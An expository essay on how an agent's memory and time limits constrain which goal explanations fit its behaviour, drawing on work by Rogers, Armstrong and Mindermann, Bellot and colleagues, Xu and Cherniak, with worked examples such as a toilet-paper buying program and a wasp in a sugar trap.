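# How memory and time limits narrow the goals that can explain an agent's behaviour

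## Goal explanations and resource limits

People often explain what a person, an animal or a computer program does by naming a goal. A squirrel buries nuts because it wants food in winter. Such explanations are mainly used for prediction. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) point out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who can treat a system as having a certain goal can form reasonable expectations about how it will behave in untested situations. But a goal predicts nothing without assumptions about what the agent takes the world to be like and how it acts on its goal. A *goal explanation* is an account of behaviour that names a goal, the agent's model of the world, and the procedure by which the agent turns the two into actions.

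Procedures use memory and time. An observer who knows how much of each an agent has can rule out the procedures that need more. Any goal explanation that relies on one of those procedures misdescribes how the agent works, so the observer can rule it out too. It is harder to determine how far this narrows the agent's possible goals.

### The wasp and the sugar trap

A wasp flies into a jar of sugar water, fails to find the way out, and dies there. Morgan Rogers, a mathematician, discussed this case in *Goal-directedness via explanations*, a 2022 sequence of posts on the web forum LessWrong. Suppose an observer judges each candidate goal by comparing what the wasp did with what it would have done to maximise that goal. A wasp that maximised the sugar it collected would stay out of the jar, because it could collect no more once it died, whereas a wasp whose goal was to end up trapped would do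 exactly what this one did. The comparison therefore favours the absurd explanation that the wasp wants to be trapped over the explanation that it wants sugar.

Rogers repairs the explanation by including the wasp's limits. The wasp wants to bring food back to the nest, the more nutritious the better, and it overestimates its chances of getting out of the jar. Given that mistake, a sugar-seeking wasp would fly in. The limit in this example is a false belief and doesn't directly involve memory or time. But the example shows how accounting for an agent's limits may change which goal looks right.

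Rogers made the proposal behind the example in *Goal-directedness*, a preliminary post of January 2022 that predates the sequence's discussion of wasps. The proposal is that an agent is goal-directed to the extent that goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does. This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. For very simple systems, the two kinds of explanation barely differ, since "the ball wants to accelerate towards the ground" is about as simple as a plain description of the fall. Rogers also wanted to distinguish goal-directedness from competence. A zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

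Later posts generalised the comparison to goals against any other kind of explanation, and gave three criteria for a better explanation. Accuracy is how well the explanation's predictions match what the agent does. Power is how much the explanation predicts at all. Newtonian gravity, applied to a charged particle in a vertical magnetic field, predicts the particle's height over time but almost nothing about its sideways motion, so it is accurate but weak. A complete record of past behaviour that predicts nothing about the future is weaker still. Simplicity is how short the explanation is, measured, for instance, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The criteria conflict, because a long enough explanation can fit anything. Rogers therefore proposed plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting behaviour as goal-directed if a slightly more complex goal adds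 a lot of accuracy.

The explanations themselves have layers, and each layer has perfect rationality as its default, with departures added as the case demands.

- The *world model* is the agent's picture of its surroundings, which may differ from the observer's. Take an animal that cannot tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. If poison is worth -100 to it and a sweet berry +2, it does best to avoid both kinds once poisonous plants make up more than about one in fifty, even though an onlooker can see perfectly good food going to waste.
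- The *goal* is a set of desired states or a reward attached to states. An observer can define it on the real world or on the world as the agent pictures it.
- *Knowledge* is what the agent can tell about the current state of the world. A player of liar's dice knows the rules and every possible roll but cannot see the other players' dice.
- *Reasoning* is how well the agent works out what follows from all this. For a chess program it includes the number of positions the program can examine per move.

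Memory and time limits bear mostly on the last two layers. Rogers saw this and remarked in passing that known facts about an agent's construction might narrow the feasible explanations, since an agent cannot be running an algorithm that needs more memory than it has, but did not develop the idea. In the last of the five posts, in August 2022, Rogers reported that the funding had ended and left the formal measure to future posts. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* index, whose entries run to April 2026, lists no later post by Rogers.

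Other researchers did finish a measure built on a related idea. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They take a utility function $U$ (a numerical score for outcomes) and consider every level of success that an agent could reach on it. For each level they find the most random policy that reaches it. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour $\pi$, and ask how much better it does than a uniform guess. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options,

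$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over those most-random policies, each of which may depend on what the agent observes. A mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8, when the cheese may lie to its left or right, scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

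This handles clumsy agents, but it models clumsiness as randomness, and the wasp's error is not random. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy which reliably brings about the worst outcome scores as high as one which reliably brings about the best, though they mention a signed version that would separate the two. A wasp that always chose the jar over a safe flower would therefore get the top score for goal-directedness with respect to food brought home, whether it had misjudged the exit or was trying to fail. The measure has no term for the agent's memory or computing time, which is fairly typical. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which builds a general model of bounded memory, finds that earlier models of resource-limited decision makers had mostly left it out.

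*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind measuring goal-directedness from behaviour and probing for goals inside a system, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, it undermines Rogers's plot and MacDermott's score. It is less of a problem for the inference from resource limits, which compares what a procedure requires with what the agent has and needs no score of goal-directedness.

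### Policies, planners and memory

David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a simple agent in *2.1 Agents and Environments*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. The agent is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day it receives the current price and the number of rolls in stock, then decides how many to order. Under one possible rule, it orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen remain and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and nothing if there are more.

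That rule is a *policy*, which gives the agent's action for each possible history of observations and so describes its complete behaviour. A *planner* is the part of a goal explanation that maps a goal to a policy. A route finder, for example, uses the same method to produce directions to the station or to the airport. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions, $\pi: h_t,\psi\mapsto a_t$. For a fixed goal $\psi$, this map is a policy. It also serves as a planner, because it gives a policy for each goal.

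A policy takes the whole history as its input, but an agent has only the current observation and whatever it has kept from earlier ones. *Working memory* is the bits that the agent can change while it acts. In the buying program, it holds the recent prices. If each price takes 10 bits (enough for any amount up to $10.23, counted in cents), a record of 20 prices takes 200 bits. *Program memory* is the bits that hold the fixed instructions and parameters, such as the 90% and the four dozen.

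*Running time* is the number of elementary steps the agent takes to produce an action. Adding up 20 prices from scratch each day takes 19 additions. A program that keeps a running total needs only two operations, adding the newest price and subtracting the oldest, but it needs extra bits of memory to hold the total.

The number of steps an agent can take depends partly on its hardware and partly on how long it can delay acting. *1.5.4 Computational Limits*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, notes that there is little use in spending ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago. In its example, an agent's answer improves the longer it computes, while the value of acting steadily falls. The agent should stop computing after about 2.5 units of time. If it continues past 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its initial guess.

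An agent with a fixed amount of working memory is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as inputs arrive and acts according to its state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, so one bit is enough to run it. A coin unlocks it, and a push through the gate locks it again. With $b$ bits, an agent has at most $2^b$ distinct states, which is about $10^{60}$ for the 200 bits of the price record. It matters that this number is finite. Poole and Mackworth point out that a controller with an unbounded (countable) number of states can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can compute. Memory would therefore not rule out anything computable for such an agent.

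### One machine or a rate of growth

A limit of a specific number of bits or steps describes one machine. Much of the theory of computation instead studies how the memory or time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A *complexity class* is a set of problems grouped by this growth. Multiplication is a polynomial-time problem, meaning that its solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, because the school method for two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ single-digit products.

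Suppose a machine can compute at most 1,000 single-digit products per action. It can multiply two 30-digit numbers by the school method, which takes 900 products, but not two 40-digit numbers, which would take 1,600. Knowing only that multiplication can be done in polynomial time is not enough to work out either figure. Similarly, a problem whose solution takes $2^n$ steps is infeasible for large $n$, but at $n=9$ the machine needs only 512 steps. An agent may therefore be able to solve the instances it actually meets even if an explanation of its behaviour involves a "hard" class of problem. Ruling this out requires the step counts for those instances, or at least a growth rate with known constants and inputs large enough for the growth to matter.

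Rogers originally described memory as constraining the complexity class of feasible explanations. After several months of reading complexity theory, Rogers called this intuition somewhat naïve and observed that much of the field concerns sequences of problems, whereas an observer wants to assess individual explanations.

### The inference from limits

For a single machine the argument is short:

1. While it acts, the agent has at most $b$ bits of working memory and at most $t$ steps per action.
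2. Explanation $E$ is true only if the agent runs a procedure that needs more than $b$ bits or more than $t$ steps.
3. So $E$ is not literally true of the agent.

The argument is valid, so any objection must be to its premises. It is widely accepted that every agent has some limit, and *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.1* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) includes such limits in its account of what a controller is. The harder part of premise 1 is measuring the limit. A shopper with a written list can use more memory than their head holds, so an observer has to decide what counts as part of the agent before counting bits.

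If $E$ leaves the method open, the word "needs" in premise 2 calls for a *lower bound*, a proof that no algorithm solves the problem with less than a stated amount of memory or time. If $E$ names one particular algorithm, the observer only has to know what that algorithm uses. The best known method doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better one may exist. For a long time mathematicians had no better way to multiply large numbers than something like the school method, which takes about $n^2$ single-digit products for two $n$-digit numbers. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that cuts the count for 1,000-digit numbers by a factor of about 17. An observer who had relied on the earlier method to declare multiplication of that size impossible for some machine could have been wrong.

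The conclusion is also limited to whether an explanation is literally true. An explanation that is wrong about how the agent works may still predict its behaviour well, and some people would consider that a reason to keep it.

Suppose the buying program has 64 bits of working memory. One explanation of its orders is that it aims to keep the household in paper at low cost by storing the last 20 prices and comparing each new price with their average. The stored prices alone take 200 bits, so this explanation is false. But *2.1 Agents and Environments* also describes a controller that needs less memory. It keeps a single number, a rolling estimate of the average, and moves it one-twentieth of the way towards each new price. A rounded version of that number fits easily into 64 bits. An observer could look for signs of this procedure after a price spike, which drops out of the exact average after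 20 days but still has a little over a third of its original weight in the rolling estimate. The memory limit therefore rules out one procedure for buying paper cheaply, but not the goal itself. To exclude the goal as well, an observer would have to show that no procedure within 64 bits leads from it to the orders that the program places.

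## Why behaviour alone fits too many goals

An agent's memory and time limits, however tight, can't completely rule out a goal on their own. Some procedures lead from any goal to any behaviour using very little memory and time, so the observer must also restrict which procedures count.

An agent's goal can be written as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. An agent that never makes mistakes always collects as much reward as possible. If the reward is zero everywhere, no policy does better than any other, so every policy is optimal and the goal fits any behaviour but predicts nothing. A reward of 1 for each step along the exact path the agent took, and 0 for everything else, fits just as well and makes that path the only optimal one. In the LessWrong post that introduced the layers of an explanation, Rogers points out that such a goal scores well on accuracy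 and power, at least until the agent does something new, but is as complex as the behaviour itself. A preference for simple explanations would seem to rule it out.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is harder when the agent may be irrational, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They examined *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that people act optimally apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that treats those as noise will infer the wrong goal. The obvious remedy is to infer the goal and the mistakes together.

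In this set-up, the agent's policy $\pi$ depends only on the current state of the world, and rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$. A pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward function is *compatible* with the agent if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so they can't learn more by watching for longer.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Running $p$ takes no more memory or time than running $\pi$, which the agent already does. So a resource limit alone cannot rule out any goal, because every goal can be paired with a planner that fits the behaviour and stays within the limit.

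A reduced version of the toilet-paper program has two states, a low price and a high price, and two actions, buy and wait. It buys when the price is low and waits when it is high. At least five explanations fit:

| Explanation | Buy at low price | Wait at low price | Buy at high price | Wait at high price | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save money | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
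| Wants to waste money | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants to follow its rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Wants to break its rule | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule regardless |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the last three rows *degenerate*. An observer can build them from the policy without learning anything about the agent's goals.

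If each reward can only be 0 or 1, this small world has 16 reward functions and four policies, which makes $4^{16}$ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the observed policy. So if an observer treats all planners as equally likely, seeing the policy doesn't change the odds between the 16 goals.

Some ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can separate goals that happen to agree in one of them. Neither fact resolves the ambiguity that arises when the planner is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest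 possible shortfall.

### Description length

Most people would reject the money-waster at once as a needlessly roundabout explanation. To test that reaction, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by shortest-program length, or *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$. Start with any compatible pair $(p,R)$. A short instruction applies $p$ to $R$, which gives the policy. From the policy, a few more short instructions build the planner that ignores its input, written $p_\pi$, or the reward for following the rule. In a language where these instructions add at most $c$ bits,

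$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c \quad\text{for every compatible pair } (p,R),$$

and the same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. None of them can be more than $c$ bits longer than the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward, with $-p$ defined by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, also costs at most $c$ bits, so

$$\left|K(-p,-R)-K(p,R)\right|\le c.$$

The size of $c$ depends on the language, and a contrived language could give the intended pair a one-character name. But $c$ matters even in an ordinary language, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. A ten-bit advantage therefore gives odds of about a thousand to one. The bound on the degenerate pairs is consistent with the intended pair being the simplest explanation, favoured by those odds.

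Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much longer instead, but their argument is informal and they call it a conjecture. An explanation that matches human judgements has to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of that difference. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people sometimes contradict their own earlier answers.

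This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. A bias must show up somewhere in a person's behaviour, so even the shortest program for their policy may have to encode it. The intended pair of planner and reward may therefore be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. In physics, the laws correspond to the planner and the initial conditions to the reward. One could make the laws trivial and put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions, but few physicists distrust simplicity for that reason.

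That reply is weaker against the reversed pair. In the table, the program that saves money and the one that wastes it differ only in the signs of two numbers and in whether they use the word "lower" or "higher". Any preference for one because it is shorter reflects a convention of the language they are written in.

### What a limit does to these pairs

To choose the highest of $n$ rewards, an agent reads $n$ values, makes $n-1$ comparisons, and stores the best value so far along with its action. Choosing the lowest takes the same time and memory. A planner that looks several moves ahead also adds rewards along each path and averages over chance events. Negating every reward negates every sum and average, so a planner that takes the minimum wherever the original took the maximum reaches the same action in the same number of steps. The negated rewards differ from the originals in their sign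 bits and take up no more memory.

A lower bound on computing time can't separate an agent that maximises $R$ from one that minimises $-R$. If finding the best action for $R$ takes at least 10,000 steps, so does finding the worst action for $-R$, because a faster method for one would give a faster method for the other. For planners with unusual biases, the agent can flip the sign of each reward as it reads it, which adds at most one step per reading. It could avoid even those steps by storing the rewards with opposite signs and reversing the planner's operations.

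The rule-following pair is a little more vulnerable to a time limit. Its reward function has to compute what the policy would do before it can reward a matching action, and a naive planner would repeat that computation for each action. If the policy takes 600 steps and the agent has 1,000, running it twice would exceed the limit. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that receives the reward function as a program, detects that it only checks for agreement with $\pi$, and runs $\pi$ once, which takes slightly over 600 steps in total. They used this construction to show that the simplicity argument still fails when running time is added to the measure of complexity. The construction works just as well under a hard limit, provided that the agent has a few steps left over.

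A memory or time limit rules out any pair of planner and goal whose planner needs more memory or time than the agent has. Suppose a chess program can examine 1,000 positions per move, and each position has about 30 legal moves. The program can search every sequence of two moves, which requires examining about 930 positions, but not every sequence of three, which requires nearly 28,000. An observer can therefore reject any explanation in which the program searches all sequences of three moves. Explanations with a two-move search remain possible, whether the program's goal is to win or to lose.

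### What would fix the sign

Even a complete description of an agent's algorithm may not reveal its goal. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an agent with two buttons it can press and a third that only an outsider can press. The agent presses its first button every turn until the outsider presses the third, then switches to its second, and switches again each time the outsider intervenes. It might want to press the first button, and the outsider forces it to stop. It might want to press the second, and the outsider frees it to do so. Or the intervention might change which button it wants to press. All three accounts fit the same algorithm, which needs one bit of memory to record the current button, apart from a count of turns until the agent shuts off.

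Knowing an agent's internal procedure can help us choose between rival explanations of its behaviour when they require the agent to compute different things. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice holds two kings in a poker game, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. When she calls, she may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will. In this hand, the two goals are exact negatives of each other. But if her procedure estimates her chances from the cards, that suggests she wants the money, while if it estimates them from Bob's confident manner, that suggests she wants him to win.

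A resource limit could help here. Only one of Bob's 990 possible hands beats Alice's. If she can evaluate only 100 hands before acting, she isn't checking them all, so an observer can rule out the explanation that she wants money and checks every hand. She might still be sampling hands, or have noticed that only the tens can beat her. The inference from procedure to goal also depends on knowing that a particular quantity in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning, because the conclusion reverses if it stands for her chance of losing.

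More observation won't show whether an agent's goal is $R$ or its negative, $-R$. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability. In the same way, an observer who gives even odds to $R$ and $-R$, each paired with a planner that makes it fit the behaviour, will keep those odds forever. To change them, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational that doesn't come from the observations.

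One candidate assumption is that the agent does better at its goal than it would by acting at random. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested this, along with a requirement that the planner be quick to compute. The first assumption rules out the money-wasting goal. If low and high prices are equally common, the buying program averages 0.25 per decision on the money-saving reward and −0.25 on the money-wasting reward, while a program that flips a coin averages 0 on both. The first assumption doesn't rule out the rule-following goal, because the buying program scores 1 on that and the coin-flipper scores 0.5. The requirement of quick computation doesn't rule it out either, because following the rule is quick.

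The assumption can also be false. A weak chess player may lose most games to a strong one and still want to win, and the wasp in the sugar trap did about as badly as possible at gathering food. Another commenter worried that human actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that assumed people were better than random at getting what they want would then infer that they wanted that future. Armstrong accepted that simple constraints remove many bad candidates, but doubted that a few constraints would leave only reasonable goals, since each adds little information and the space of goals is very large.

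I think this is right about the direction, because the observer needs to assume a lower bound on the agent's competence, and a memory or time limit gives an upper bound.

### Rogers's four-part conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann shift complexity between the planner and the reward. Rogers conjectured that an observer can shift it into any of an explanation's four layers, and that making any one layer complex enough would fit any behaviour as closely as one likes, even with the other layers kept as simple as possible. A limit on the agent affects the four layers differently.

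1. *World model.* The goal is simple and the agent reasons perfectly, but about a contrived picture of the world. If the agent consults this picture while acting, it has to store it. An agent with 64 bits for the purpose can't hold 100 independent yes-or-no facts.
2. *Goal.* The agent sees the world as the observer does and pursues an elaborate goal. Rewarding the exact path through 1,000 choices between two actions takes about 1,000 bits if the choices have no pattern. An agent with less memory isn't consulting such a list.
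3. *Knowledge.* The agent has a simple goal and a correct picture of how the world works, but odd gaps in what it can tell about the current situation. Ignorance doesn't use up memory, so a limit mainly excludes explanations that credit the agent with remembering too much. It can't exclude gaps that come from poor sensors.
4. *Reasoning.* The agent has a simple goal and full knowledge but departs from good reasoning in complicated ways. A time limit restricts how much it can work out. It leaves the planner that always chooses the worst action and the one that ignores the goal.

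Some parts have more support than others. Rogers credits Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, with a general proof of the second, and thinks Armstrong's argument more or less establishes the fourth. The first extends a suggestion by the researcher Adam Shimi. Rogers acknowledges that the unproved parts need to be stated more precisely before anyone can prove or refute them.

If the conjecture holds, memory limits mostly rule out explanations that an observer has lengthened to match a long record of behaviour. They do little to rule out an explanation built from the agent's own program, because that program already fits in the agent's memory.

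Resource limits, unlike a preference for simplicity, can exclude explanations that are simple to state but take too much computation to run. Rogers's proposal on LessWrong was to count the complexity of an agent's departures from rationality, but not that of the rational default. "It plays perfect chess" is then a very short explanation, though no existing computer could carry it out by searching every game to its end. A resource limit can exclude this explanation because it also counts the computation that the rational default requires.

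### Predicting behaviour in new environments

Someone who only needs predictions may not care whether an agent maximises $R$ or minimises $-R$. But prediction has limits even when the goal is known. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its world model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the known environment. The observer is then uncertain only about the rest of the world model.

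In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. Forty per cent of patients are at the level of interest, and all of them recover under treatment 1, compared with half under treatment 0. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will it choose?

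The data cover only the 40% who were at that level anyway, so they don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug moved them there. Recovery under treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 40% (if none of the others recover) to 100%, and under treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1-0.2=0.8$. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match all the data but lead to opposite choices. In one, treatment 1 cures 80% and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, they cure 40% and 80%.

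Their general condition compares worst and best cases in the same way. Let $z$ be the value that the intervention imposes, $Y=1$ a good outcome, and $P_d$ the observed probabilities under decision $d$. When the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can exclude decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z,Y=1) > P_{d^*}(z,Y=1)+1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the worst result $d$ could have, and the right side is the best $d^*$ could have. The condition is easier to meet if $z$ was already common. Suppose 90% of patients had been at that level, and the share of all patients who were at that level and recovered was 70% under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. The comparison would then be 0.7 against 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the observer could exclude treatment 0.

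Observing the agent in several environments where it is grounded tightens the bounds. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the change is completely unspecified, the observer can't exclude any decision. Knowing part of the change helps somewhat. In an older population where 90% of patients are at the level of interest, the guaranteed minimum for treatment 1's advantage is −0.55, compared with −0.4 when the drug fixes everyone's level.

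Relaxing the other assumptions widens the range. If the agent's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (using a standard distance between probability distributions), the minimum in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent pursues a private measure of health that agrees with the observed one in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the minimum falls to −0.64. With no assumed connection between the two measures, the minimum is −1, and ambiguity about the agent's goals leaves the observer unable to predict anything from its behaviour.

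Bellot and colleagues represent bounded rationality by a single number, $\lambda$. The agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than $\lambda$. That makes the agent less predictable, whereas an actual memory limit could make it more predictable by reducing the number of world models it might have. A memory limit wouldn't distinguish between the two treatment models, because both sort patients into the same five types and need tables of the same size. It would also be hard to apply, since a world model in Bellot and colleagues' framework only has to represent the agent's decisions mathematically, and the agent need not contain anything like it.

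## Whether an explanation must describe something the agent could compute

A memory or time limit can rule out a goal explanation only if the explanation implies that the agent carries out some computation. "The mouse wants the cheese" might imply that something inside the mouse represents the cheese and works out a route to it. Or it might just be a convenient way to predict where the mouse will go, in which case the size of the mouse's memory seems irrelevant.

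### Explanations as tools for prediction

The economist Milton Friedman defended the predictive reading in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that an observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player judges every angle exactly, knows the equations of motion and solves them instantly. Nobody thinks players do this, but Friedman trusted the prediction because players must somehow be able to reach much the same result to count as experts. Economists call this an *as-if* explanation, and Friedman used the same reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit.

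On this view, the explanation can hold even if solving the equations takes more memory than a player has, as long as the player can use some other method that produces good shots. If a lower bound showed that no such method existed, the explanation would be wrong about the shots themselves.

Dennett's *intentional stance* works in a similar way. The observer works out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, people playing against a chess computer usually expect a strong reply without thinking about the program. Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with predicting from a system's design (an alarm clock will ring at the time set on it) or from its physics. In his view, a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, even if it contains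 nothing that looks like a written-out goal.

Rogers takes much the same view in a LessWrong post. Suppose an observer explains a robot's behaviour by one algorithm, then opens the robot and finds another. If the observer's algorithm is simpler and produces the same behaviour, Rogers counts it as the better explanation because it predicts the robot more efficiently. This is hard to reconcile with the post's remark that an agent cannot be implementing an algorithm that needs more memory than it has. If an explanation doesn't have to match the robot's algorithm, its memory requirement shouldn't count against it either. Preferring explanations that identify the causes of behaviour would remove the conflict. Rogers mentioned this suggestion, which came up at a conference, but did not yet see how to include it.

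### Explanations as descriptions of mechanism

Mark Xu distinguishes the two readings in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. People are behaviourally honest if they tend to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if they value telling it. Similarly, an agent is *behaviourally goal-directed* if goals help to predict its actions, and *mechanistically goal-directed* if its internal workings divide, roughly, into a compact goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. Because the mechanistic reading makes claims about the agent's internal workings, the agent's memory and time limits constrain it directly.

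Xu draws an analogy with two kinds of finite automaton. In a deterministic automaton, each state and input lead to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a sequence of inputs if any series of choices ends in an accepting state. For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same sequences, so nobody can tell from inputs and outputs alone which kind a machine is. Xu calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that it is simpler to describe as a nondeterministic automaton, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic.

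The simpler description of a behaviour can hide how much memory the behaviour requires. Take a machine that accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the tenth digit from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states for this, because it can guess which 1 is tenth from the end and then count nine more digits. A deterministic automaton has to remember the last ten digits, which takes 1,024 states, or ten bits. A device with four bits of memory couldn't do the task. It has 16 states, more than the 11 in the nondeterministic description, but a real device can't rely on lucky guesses.

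Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. Xu's example is a maze-solver that may be using good rules of thumb or a depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up to the last untried turning. Knowing the agent's memory limit can sometimes rule out a mechanism. In a maze with loops, the usual depth-first search records which junctions it has visited, so a robot with 20 bits of working memory can't be running it from memory in a maze with 100 junctions. Keeping one hand on the wall serves the same goal as the search, but it takes almost no memory and gets the robot out of any maze whose walls are all connected.

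Xu conjectures that an agent that is behaviourally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed if its goals are complicated enough and its environments varied enough. Xu leaves open how much optimisation an agent could store in advance as rules of thumb. Until someone answers that question, an observer can't infer from successful behaviour that an agent is searching.

### Smith's match and the structure of memory

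Cherniak (1983) argued in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* that observers need a model of memory even just to predict what people do. In one of his examples, Smith believes that a flame can ignite petrol, believes that the match in his hand is lit, and isn't suicidal. He holds the match close to a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. An observer who assumes that Smith acts on everything he believes has to give up one of those three claims, and might well conclude that he wants to die.

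In Cherniak's explanation, all three are true. Smith needed light, so he searched what he knew about illumination. His belief that flames ignite petrol was stored in a different mental file, under means of ignition, and the two beliefs never came to mind together.

The explanation relies on a standard model from the psychology of the time. Short-term memory holds about six meaningful items, each for less than half a minute unless the person rehearses it. Long-term memory has no practical size limit, but a belief stored there mostly can't affect an action or serve as a premise until the person retrieves it. A search covers only part of long-term memory, so a person may hold related beliefs for years without connecting them. At least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds caused clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot meant no bacteria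 were growing there, but they didn't consider that the moulds might be releasing something antibacterial.

The model also allows a person to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, which decision and game theorists often treat as impossible. The person may never have had all three comparisons in mind at once.

Cherniak claims more generally that an agent counts as having beliefs and desires only if it attempts some of the actions that suit them, but that no real agent attempts all of those actions. To predict which ones it will attempt, an observer needs to know what the agent is likely to have in mind. If that is right, the predictive and mechanistic readings overlap, because the observer can't predict well what Smith will do without describing part of how his memory works.

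Smith's mistake couldn't have been predicted from a limit on the number of bits or items he can hold in memory, though, because two beliefs fit easily into a memory of six items. The explanation depends on how his beliefs are filed, and an observer who infers the filing from the mistake itself can excuse almost any lapse in the same way. The explanation would be more convincing with separate evidence, such as a test showing that Smith is slow to recall fire risks whenever he is thinking about lighting.

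Memory also affects what counts as rational. Someone who says "at least one of my beliefs is false" makes their beliefs inconsistent. That would be absurd for a person with only one belief. Real people have too many beliefs to list, stored in separate parts of memory that they rarely compare, so some of them probably conflict already and admitting it does little harm. Cherniak concludes that nobody can properly judge whether an action is rational without a theory of the agent's memory.

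The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes some theories that dismiss limits on memory and time as irrelevant to how people ought to reason, and others that try to accommodate them. The choice affects which goals an observer infers, because an observer who treats Smith as ideally rational will take the lit match as evidence about whether he wants to live.

### Where a limit applies

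In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts. For example, a cash register computes sums, but it may do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or transistors.

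A memory limit is a fact about the implementation, and it excludes algorithms that need more memory than is available. It excludes a claim at the computational level only if no algorithm that fits within the limit could compute the function. The *tractable cognition thesis*, that human minds compute only functions that some procedure can compute in a realistic time, applies a limit at the computational level. Friedman's explanation of the billiard player and Dennett's of the chess computer are also at this level, so facts about one algorithm don't count against them.

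A robot leaves its charger and walks along a featureless corridor until a buzzer sounds, then turns round, walks back and stops. It can't detect the charger, so it has to keep track of how far it has gone, using three bits of working memory. On every walk so far, the buzzer has sounded after seven steps or fewer, and the robot has stopped exactly at the charger. An observer concludes that it wants to get back to the charger and counts its steps to do so.

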